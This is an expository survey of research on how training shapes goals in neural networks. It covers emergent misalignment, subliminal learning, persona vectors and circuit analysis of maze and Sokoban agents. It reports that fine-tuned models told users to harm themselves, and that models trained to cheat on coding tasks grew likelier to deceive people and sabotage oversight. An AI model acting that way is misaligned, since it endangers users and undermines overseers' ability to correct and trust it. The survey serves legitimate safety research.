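When different runs produce different goals, estimating the probability of each goal takes many runs. If 30% of runs produce a given goal, the standard error of an estimate is about 5 percentage points with 100 runs, but about 26 with three. Developers cannot afford to train their largest models 100 times. They could estimate the probabilities from small models, but the findings of Fehlauer and colleagues give reason to doubt that small and large models vary between seeds in the same way.

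### Do capable networks converge?

Networks also appear to become more alike as they improve, even when their architectures and training data differ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks represented images in more similar ways. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They offer three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and a bias toward simple solutions narrows the choice further.

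Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models using pictures and matching captions. For each pair, they listed the picture's nearest neighbours according to the vision model and the caption's nearest neighbours according to the language model, then counted how many items the lists shared. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. The best score was 0.16, or between one and two neighbours in ten. That is well above chance but far from the maximum of 1, and they leave open whether it counts as strong alignment.

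Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that part of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure similarity. Wide networks give so many numbers for each input that some will match by chance. If two unrelated representations have d₁ and d₂ independent dimensions with a variance of 1, the squared covariances between them, estimated from n examples, add up on average to

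d₁d₂/(n − 1)

and not to zero. Deep networks add another problem, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 30-layer networks offer 900 chances to find one.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures and captions no longer matched, then measured how similar the models still appeared. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a popular measure that compares the representations as a whole, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. As models become more capable, they therefore agree more about which things are similar to each other, but not about the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale,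 which makes the contrast harder to interpret.

None of this implies that networks converge on the same goal. Two CoinRun agents could represent the coin and the end wall in the same way, yet one could pursue the coin and the other the wall. The argument from many tasks applies only where the tasks constrain the network, so it gives no reason to expect networks to learn the same goal when the training data do not distinguish between the possible ones. Convergent representations could still make a theory of goals easier to build, because different models would have similar sets of things they might pursue.

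### How much do small changes matter?

Small random changes to a trained network's weights may well leave its goal unchanged, because in a solution with a low LLC, the weights can move in many directions with little effect on the loss. But the loss is measured on the training data, so the network's behaviour could still change in situations where two goals conflict. Seed experiments do not test this because they vary the starting weights and the order of the data, not the trained weights.

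Small changes to the data can change a goal, as a few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. In Brown and Young's mazes, an agent trained to find a red cross later preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained to find a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Their coarse model accounts for this reversal by giving each feature a strength, estimated from the agents' choices. The strengths are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, so the stronger feature prevails in both cases. Because the theory includes the property that changed, this is more like a macroscopic change, such as heating a gas, than an effect of microscopic detail.

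In emergent misalignment, training a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that this effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few well-behaved examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a superficial difference in the data while preserving its meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

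Other parts of the training setup seem to matter less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They could also use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. Emergent misalignment may therefore depend on coarse properties of the original model as well as on details of the data.

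### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is surprising evidence about small details in data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything other than numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats.

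Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between independently initialized models. They also had a mathematical explanation, which a simplified case illustrates. Suppose the two models start from the same weights θ₀, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For some input x, let g be the slope of the output with respect to the weights. By the straight-line approximation, the teacher's output differs from the student's by g · d. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

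Δ = η(g · d)g

The part of this change that lies along the teacher's own change is proportional to

d · Δ = η(g · d)²

This is never negative, whatever the input. If d was a gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for cats, a small step by the student in response to numbers will also tend to increase its preference for cats. If the models start from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs is unrelated to cats, and the argument fails.

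The same calculation suggests how so little information per example can have a large effect. Small pushes in the same direction accumulate, so 10,000 of them have 10,000 times the effect of one. Random pushes mostly cancel, so 10,000 of them would typically have about 100 times the effect of one. A goal could therefore be robust to random noise in the data but vulnerable to a faint pattern that runs through all of it.

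Later experiments complicate the claim about shared weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common, using two families of small open models called Pythia and OLMo. They counted a student as a success if its preference for the target animal was stronger than that of every control student, and measured the rise in the animal's probability among the successes:

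| Models | What teacher and student shared | Students that succeeded | Median rise among successes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Initial weights but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
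| OLMo | Training text but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Shared initial weights therefore help in Pythia but are not necessary. In the bottom Pythia row, 5,010 students succeeded, while chance would rarely produce more than 586. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that the models must start very similar to connect the same biases with the same numbers. In OLMo, shared initial weights gave no advantage unless the training text was also the same.

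Seed comparisons like these need careful checking. Tang and colleagues wanted to use models from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 45 additional Pythia training runs. They found that the released models that were supposed to differ only in their initial weights had the same initial weights, so they had to train their own.

They also found that a coarse statistic can produce much of the effect. They generated lists by drawing each number independently at random, with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's lists. These lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only between 5% and 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers had largely destroyed the effect. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its lists, transfer was no longer consistently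 stronger between copies of the same model.

Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as a fragile artefact of LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small component added to a frozen model. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for components of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it does not require LoRA.

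The fragility that Nief and colleagues found still matters for the question of goals. One of their students learned from a teacher that loved wolves, with a standing instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. With that instruction, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model. When the instruction correctly identified it as Qwen, the figure was about 1%. A preference that vanishes when the instruction changes is hardly a learned goal, if a goal is something a network pursues in unfamiliar situations. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that most such experiments cannot distinguish a student that has learned to prefer owls from one that has only learned the concept of owls.

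Even so, any theory that describes data by its meaning clearly fails the second test on subliminal learning. Numbers from a cat-loving teacher and an ordinary one are equally meaningless to a human reader, yet they can produce different students. Nief and colleagues also found that the random seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed used in training, so two datasets from the same teacher can have different effects. A theory that described the data by its effect on the weights might do better, but applying it would require detailed knowledge of the student model.

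### What does finer detail add?

Brown and Young's mazes are the best case for the third test. A set of object scores predicted about 90% of an agent's held-back choices. If those scores are the agent's goal, finer detail about the network could improve the prediction for at most the remaining 10%.

Predicting the choices from the training history was a little harder. A single model with 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents, picked the preferred object in 87.7% of the pairs where the agent had a clear preference. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers this figure to 79%. Brown and Young also measured the error in the predicted probabilities, which was 0.368 for uniform guessing, 0.151 for the shared model, and 0.092 for scores fitted separately to each agent's own choices, which required 7,152 numbers. The shared model therefore achieved about 79% of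 the separate scores' improvement over uniform guessing. The rest is what an observer could gain by examining each agent individually, although some of it may come from fitting the scores to the same choices they had to predict.

A single number is less adequate for language models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models, using 13 datasets for the narrow training. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different profiles across the eight kinds, so the overall rate alone is not enough to predict how a particular model will behave.

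Accuracy was also a poor guide to how the BERT copies handled new sentences, but an observer who knew which basin a copy was in could have predicted much about this. Even when one summary quantity fails, then, another may work. In the mazes, the shared model did as well with eight numbers per agent as with ten, partly because an agent's preference for an object was close to the sum of its preferences for the object's colour and shape. The wolf-loving student would need a more complicated description, because its preference depended on what the instructions called it.

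## Can a few internal directions summarise a language model's dispositions?

Brown and Young could summarise a maze agent's preferences with eight numbers because the mazes contained only a few colours and shapes. Researchers have looked for a similar summary of language models, using a few directions in the activations that correspond to dispositions such as malice or flattery. Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated questions.

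Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) to answer programming requests with insecure code. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to be helpful and harmless, but the fine-tuned model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money, or called for the eradication of humanity. Nothing in the training examples resembled these answers, and a version fine-tuned on secure code did not give them.

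How often the model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the original researchers had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Other teams have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical, financial and legal advice. As in CoinRun, the original training data fit two descriptions, "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and the model learned more of the second than anyone intended.

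### Reading and steering a disposition

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) developed an automatic way to find the direction for a trait, which they call a persona vector. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers write instructions that bring out the trait, such as evil, and opposite instructions that suppress it.
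2. The model answers the same questions under both. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep those that are coherent and clearly show the intended trait.
3. They average the activations at one layer over each group of answers and subtract one average from the other:

v = h₊ − h₋

Subtracting one group's average from the other's largely cancels whatever the two groups share, such as the subject of wallets. In a model with only two activations, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) would give v = (2, 0), so the first activation would represent the trait and the second would be irrelevant.

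To read the trait from a new activation h, researchers measure how far h extends along v. To steer the model, they change h while the model is writing:

h_new = h + cv/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. A positive c adds the trait and a negative c removes it. Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes, since a direction could correlate with malice without doing so. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Runjin Chen and colleagues could use these vectors to predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced.

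In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-4o's activations for causes of misalignment without naming a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 2.1 million features, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest responded to texts in which morally questionable characters used toxic language, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

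The rise in this one feature's activity separated all the misaligned models in the experiment from all the aligned ones. It also began before misaligned answers appeared. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared by 25% bad data for health advice and by 75% for code.

However, no single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviours in any of the fine-tuned models. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors.

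Domingues and colleagues measured how much a single behavioural score leaves out. The standard misalignment rate was a good guide to the average size of the change across their eight behaviours, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it left about 40% of the variation between behavioural profiles unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with exactly the same rate, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. The largest differences were usually in deception. A useful summary of a model's dispositions would therefore need several numbers, though perhaps not many.

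Different models may share some of these numbers. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the directions for many roles a model can play and finds the line along which they vary most. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lie at one end, and evaluators and consultants at the other. The roles' positions on this line correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models tested. But the line seems to measure how far a role is from the usual assistant, and a role such as a ghost can be far from the assistant without being malicious.

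Later tests of individual traits gave less consistent results. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examines 53 traits and reports that the direction for a trait such as evil can act as an ordinary personality trait in one model and as part of the safety behaviour in another. It also cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable, so successfully steering a model with a direction does not show that the model itself uses that exact direction.

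*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that steering original models away from a trait kept its rate below 6%, mostly without making their answers incoherent. The exception was a Llama model steered away from making things up, whose coherence fell to 40%. The steering vectors also seemed partly entangled with the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, so changing one trait could change another.

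### Why training picks the general solution

Even a perfect persona vector would not explain why training a model on bad medical advice makes it malicious in general. Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated this by building a model that had learned only to give bad medical advice, so that they could compare it with the generally malicious one.

They began with ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The resulting model gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not separate the two behaviours. The model still became broadly misaligned when one-sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with less than that it learned neither behaviour well.

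They succeeded only by penalizing changes outside medicine. Training minimized

L_med + βD

where L_med is the loss on the bad medical answers and D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities on other subjects have moved from those of the original model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network can therefore implement the narrow solution, but ordinary training does not find it.

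With a weaker penalty, some models appeared to have no general misalignment, but it emerged when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. These models had learned the general solution, and the penalty had only kept its effect too weak to show.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained three pairs of narrow and general solutions, each altering a single layer of a 48-layer model. One pair used a steering vector and the other two used LoRA components of different sizes. They first tested efficiency, meaning how low the loss gets for a change of a given size. They multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change.

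To test stability, they mixed each learned change x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy

If y is as long as x, the result has that length too, so only its direction changes. At ε = 0.6, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the original change plus 0.6 times the noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. When training continued from the narrow solution without the penalty, the models became generally misaligned again.

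The general solution had the lower loss, which is surprising because all the training questions were medical. Commenters on the work suggested that this is because a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the training answer. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.85, for a loss of 0.16. The narrow model gives it 0.95 on nine questions in ten, but misclassifies the tenth and gives it 0.05. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.86, but its average loss is 0.35. This hypothesis still needs a direct test.

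A simpler explanation for the gap is that the narrow model had to satisfy the penalty as well as fit the data. The last test is therefore the most convincing of the three, because training still moved to the general solution after the penalty was removed.

This is a coarse explanation of which disposition training produces, because it uses only summary quantities (loss, the size of a change and resistance to noise) that make no reference to medicine or malice. The noise test is loosely related to the breadth of a solution in singular learning theory, although Turner, Soligo and colleagues did not estimate an LLC. The preference for a small change resembles the two-cue problem, where gradient descent found the weights with the smallest norm. Unlike in CoinRun, where the two solutions were tied on the training data, the general solution here fitted the data better.

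Like the LLC results, this explanation is incomplete because the researchers had to produce both solutions before they could compare them. The general solution is also efficient only because one small change to the model can produce bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and dreams of world domination together, so something must have linked these behaviours before fine-tuning began.

### Where the general concept comes from

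Wang and colleagues suspect that broad misalignment originates in pretraining. A model that learns to predict text has to predict what villains say, and villains tend to be bad in several ways at once. Fine-tuning on malicious answers can then lower the loss by making the model more like such a character. Their reinforcement learning experiments support this explanation. Rewarding bad advice also produced broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a complete malicious answer. This suggests that the model already had the concept of such a character and that training only had to steer the model towards it.

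Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors in 17 snapshots from the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. They could extract the vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors could still steer the finished assistant. The vectors may have existed even sooner, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text.

The early versions were crude, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the final vectors (an angle of about 73 degrees). Traits also developed at different rates. The steering effect for evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

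*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested the role of pretraining data more directly in a small artificial model. It varied the amount of misaligned data in pretraining, then fine-tuned the model to misbehave on one task. For a hard task, the ratio of the change in other domains to the change in the trained domain rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the amount of misaligned data increased. This fits the idea that pretraining creates the link between domains, but the tasks were simple operations on sequences, which are very different from human malice.

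### How robust are the effect and its directions?

The training data can also mislead researchers about what has changed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to cure the model's misalignment permanently because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Length did not explain the original misalignment, which the researchers reproduced.

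Rao and colleagues also tested a proposed internal sign of the change. Turner and colleagues (2025) had found that the weights of a LoRA component turned sharply when misalignment appeared. If vₜ stands for those weights at step t, one can measure such a turn by the cosine of the angle between

vₜ₊₅ − vₜ and vₜ₋₅ − vₜ

The measure is −1 when the weights move in a straight line and +1 when they reverse. It spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the changes in misalignment. In later phases it rose and fell many times, whether the model was getting better or worse.

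This is good evidence against using turns in the weights as a sign of a new disposition. It is weaker evidence against persona features, because Wang and colleagues measured those in the activations, and Rao and colleagues tested only one base model. Their results still suggest that anyone who finds an internal signature should check it over several rounds of training and on data matched for superficial traits.

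Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice developed very similar misalignment directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that this similarity depended on the format of the data. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with an average of −0.04.

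The Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. When Li and colleagues presented the same material as either advice or code, the code versions produced much less misalignment than the advice versions. There may be a shared direction for bad advice, but a universal direction for malice looks unlikely.

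Susceptibility also varies greatly between models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three more with one. Larger models were more susceptible in their experiments, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. In the Domingues study, the average change ranged from 0.565 for a Ministral model to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen figure may be so low because LoRA reached only part of that model's unusual architecture.

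### Does the training loss reveal misalignment?

In emergent misalignment, the ordinary training loss can indicate how misaligned a model has become. Zhang and colleagues found that, in most cases, models became more misaligned on unrelated questions as their loss on the narrow data fell. They also fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice using many different learning schedules. Runs with lower training loss tended to have worse alignment scores on 320 questions about harmful behaviour (correlation 0.84).

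Exceptions to this pattern shrank as the researchers asked more questions. With only 24 of the 320 questions, one run scored 14 points higher on a 100-point alignment scale than a run with higher loss, but with all 320 the largest such gap was 1.5 points.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that the loss cannot identify a goal. All these runs seem to have been approaching the same general solution, and the loss measured their progress. The penalized models of Turner, Soligo and colleagues learned a different solution, giving bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned.

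Schreiber and Goldstein add that models usually learn the task before they become misaligned. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. One DeepSeek run reached this point at step 8 of 40. The two findings are compatible if the loss keeps falling after a model has learned to write insecure code, as the model grows more confident in each answer.

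Stopping training early might therefore prevent much of the misalignment, but a model that passes the test may still have changed. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, an early-stopped Qwen model behaved much like the fully trained one, although an early-stopped DeepSeek model did not. Another reason for caution is that the toxic persona feature rose before any bad answers appeared.

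### Is malice a goal?

Most of these experiments score a model's answers to separate questions. They show that the model has become more likely to say malicious things, which is a disposition. A goal would require the model's behaviour to steer towards some outcome, even in unfamiliar situations.

Malice after fine-tuning often seems too unstable to be summarised by a few internal directions. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the ends of eight questions, which left their meaning almost unchanged. The average malice of the answers to a question then varied by 51.5 to 74.1 points out of 100, depending on the model. An agent trying to cause harm would have no reason to stop because of random tokens at the end of a question.

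Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found a related instability when they asked four models to play various characters and complete a questionnaire about moral values. Fine-tuning on insecure code made each character's answers 65% less consistent on average, while fine-tuning on secure code caused a smaller drop. Costa and Vicente argue that the misaligned models had become worse at keeping any character consistent. If they are right, it is too simple to say that these models have taken on a villain's character.

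Some behaviour comes closer to pursuing an outcome. Wang and colleagues report that models trained to cheat on coding tasks became more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight, even though they scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The toxic persona feature was also more active in these models. But sabotage in a test can still be a habit. To tell whether a model is pursuing an outcome, researchers would need to see whether it overcomes new obstacles to achieve the same result.

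It is harder to show that a model has a goal in the internal sense. Steering experiments show that a persona direction can influence what the model writes, but the direction need not represent anything the model is trying to bring about. *Where is the Mind?* calls such directions "gateway features" because they change which of the model's other behaviours become available, which makes them more like a general setting than a target. Audits of models with deliberately hidden objectives come closer to testing for a target, because the researchers know what the model should be pursuing.

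### Could anyone have predicted the direction?

Researchers can extract a persona vector for evil before they fine-tune a model, but to predict the effect of fine-tuning, they also need to know which direction the new dataset will push the model in. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that insecure code pushes a model's weights in directions closer to those of the model's broadly harmful answers than secure code does, but it measured this on models that were already misaligned.

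Li and colleagues came closer to a prediction by measuring, for each question, how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the fine-tuning data. The smaller this distance, the more malicious the answers became after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped similar questions and reported the best layer, and both choices make the correlation look stronger. The method predicts which questions will get misaligned answers after fine-tuning on a dataset already known to cause misalignment, but not whether a new dataset will cause it.

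Zhang and colleagues similarly used activity before fine-tuning to explain 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, but they first had to fit their model to scores from misaligned models. A developer would not have those scores for a new dataset.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the effects of fine-tuning can be forecast. The forecaster is given a model, a dataset and a possible failure, such as deception or flattery, and estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure more common. None of the test datasets or models had been used to build the forecaster, and the models were stronger than any it had learned from.

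Their best method has an AI system read the data and rate how strongly and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with the failure's past frequency and the model's behaviour before fine-tuning. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it did not, the method gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Leading language models that read a sample of the data and guessed ranked the pair correctly between 48% and 65% of the time (chance is 50%). Chen and colleagues measured the failures with multiple-choice questions, so their success may not carry over fully to open conversation.

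The forecast relies mostly on how broadly the data encourage bad behaviour, which fits the finding that training tends to produce general solutions. But it comes from reading the examples and from experience with earlier models, not from a theory of training that predicts the internal direction. Karkada and colleagues could calculate word2vec's features in advance from the statistics of the text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues leave open even which parts of the pretraining data create persona vectors, so researchers can find a direction only after a model has formed it.

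## What can circuits reveal about a network's goal?

A persona direction can show that a model has become more malicious, but not how the model gets from an input to an action. Circuit analysis tries to trace those steps. The strongest reason to do so is underspecification, meaning that different goals can fit the same training reward. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that looks for the coin and one that runs to the right earn the same reward in training. They act differently when someone moves the coin only because their computations differ.

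In a simple game, researchers can move the coin and watch what the agent does. With a language model, they may not know which situation would tell two possible goals apart, and the model may recognize a test and behave differently. Studying its internal computation could then reveal something about its goal that its behaviour so far does not.

### The maze-solving agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find a goal inside a trained agent. The agent was a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

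The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy using three distances: the walking distance from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between the same two points, and the distance from the cheese to the corner. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the walking distance. This is odd for an agent that only favours short routes, since cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away. They concluded that the agent had at least two goals and that the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

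The network processes the maze in channels, each of which is a grid of activations that correspond to positions in the image. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. The researchers next watched these channels as the cheese moved and found 11 whose positive activations followed it.

A channel could follow the cheese without affecting the agent's choices, so the researchers tested the 11 channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they locate the cheese, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, such a swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork 11% of the time, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. The channels therefore influence the agent mostly through the location of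 the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

The most striking result came from editing a single number. When the researchers set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the matching place in the maze. To measure their control, they took the probability of each correct step along the direct route and calculated the geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

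In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the probability of a correct move at each step averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.7 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

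Mini and colleagues also tried to turn the agent's interest in cheese up and down. They calculated a "cheese vector" as the difference between the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. If these vectors measured how much the agent wanted something, both adding and subtracting them should change its behavior. A simpler explanation for the cheese result is that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the agent. They found that subtracting it often had the same effect as keeping the network from perceiving cheese at that location.

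This limits what the 11 channels reveal about a goal. They seem to represent where the cheese is, but a person can know where the nearest bakery is without having bread as a goal. The later layers must turn that location into movement and weigh it against the network's tendency to head for the corner, and the researchers did not trace how. They did show that the network represents the location of a possible target and uses it to choose moves. That is much of what having a goal in the internal sense requires, but it doesn't explain why the network goes to the cheese in one maze and the corner in another.

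### An agent with several targets

A later project found that a network can also represent a target without dedicated channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines an agent trained on the game Heist. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. Even in a maze without locks, where it could go straight to the gem, it went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

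The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths, whereas the cheese had its own channel. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent collect the green key first in 94% of trials. When the researcher set the activations in some regions of the maze to zero, the agent avoided those regions, whichever objects they contained. Strong negative activations seem to mark the places the agent still has to visit, and they fade as it collects the objects.

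Sparse autoencoders, which might have separated the objects into distinct features, found the same shared pattern. The agent pursued the green key even though a search of the middle layers would find no "green key" channel, so the lack of such a channel would not show that the agent lacked that goal. The project covered one small network, mostly at a single point in training. According to the project, adding a constant to a whole layer may also redirect the agent by a different route from the one the network normally uses, so successful steering does not prove that the explanation is right.

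### Plans in Sokoban

The best evidence that a target drives a network's choices comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents studied use a network called DRC, which processes each position several times before moving. Its designers did not build in a planner or a model of the rules, but it behaves as if it plans. For example, it solves more levels when it has extra time to compute. However, a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behavior.

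Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard. In their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They tested this in three steps:

1. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Probes that read the agent's activations did far better than probes that read the board, so the information came from the agent's own processing.
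2. They watched these predictions develop. The predicted pushes joined up into routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When it had to stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate.
3. They changed the plan. In levels with a short and a long route, they edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent towards the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level the long way.

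Editing the last layer worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's own route, compared with 27.8% for random edits of about the same size. For the route of a box, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%.

The third step separates a plan from something that merely correlates with one. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), most probes predicted well, but only the probe for box directions had a strong effect when the researchers used it to edit the network. A likely reason, given by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, is that the probes also relied on channels that correlated with the plan but were not part of it.

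Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the network's 96 hidden channels by hand instead of using probes. They identified 59 as path channels, which store planned movements. One, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Some of that difference comes from the larger number of path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share solved by 41.3%. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement redirected the agent 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the corresponding probe.

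They then used the weights to explain how the network builds a plan. Some weights start a path at each box and each target, and others extend it one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained with different random seeds, so a circuit can be reproducible even though describing it takes a lot of detail.

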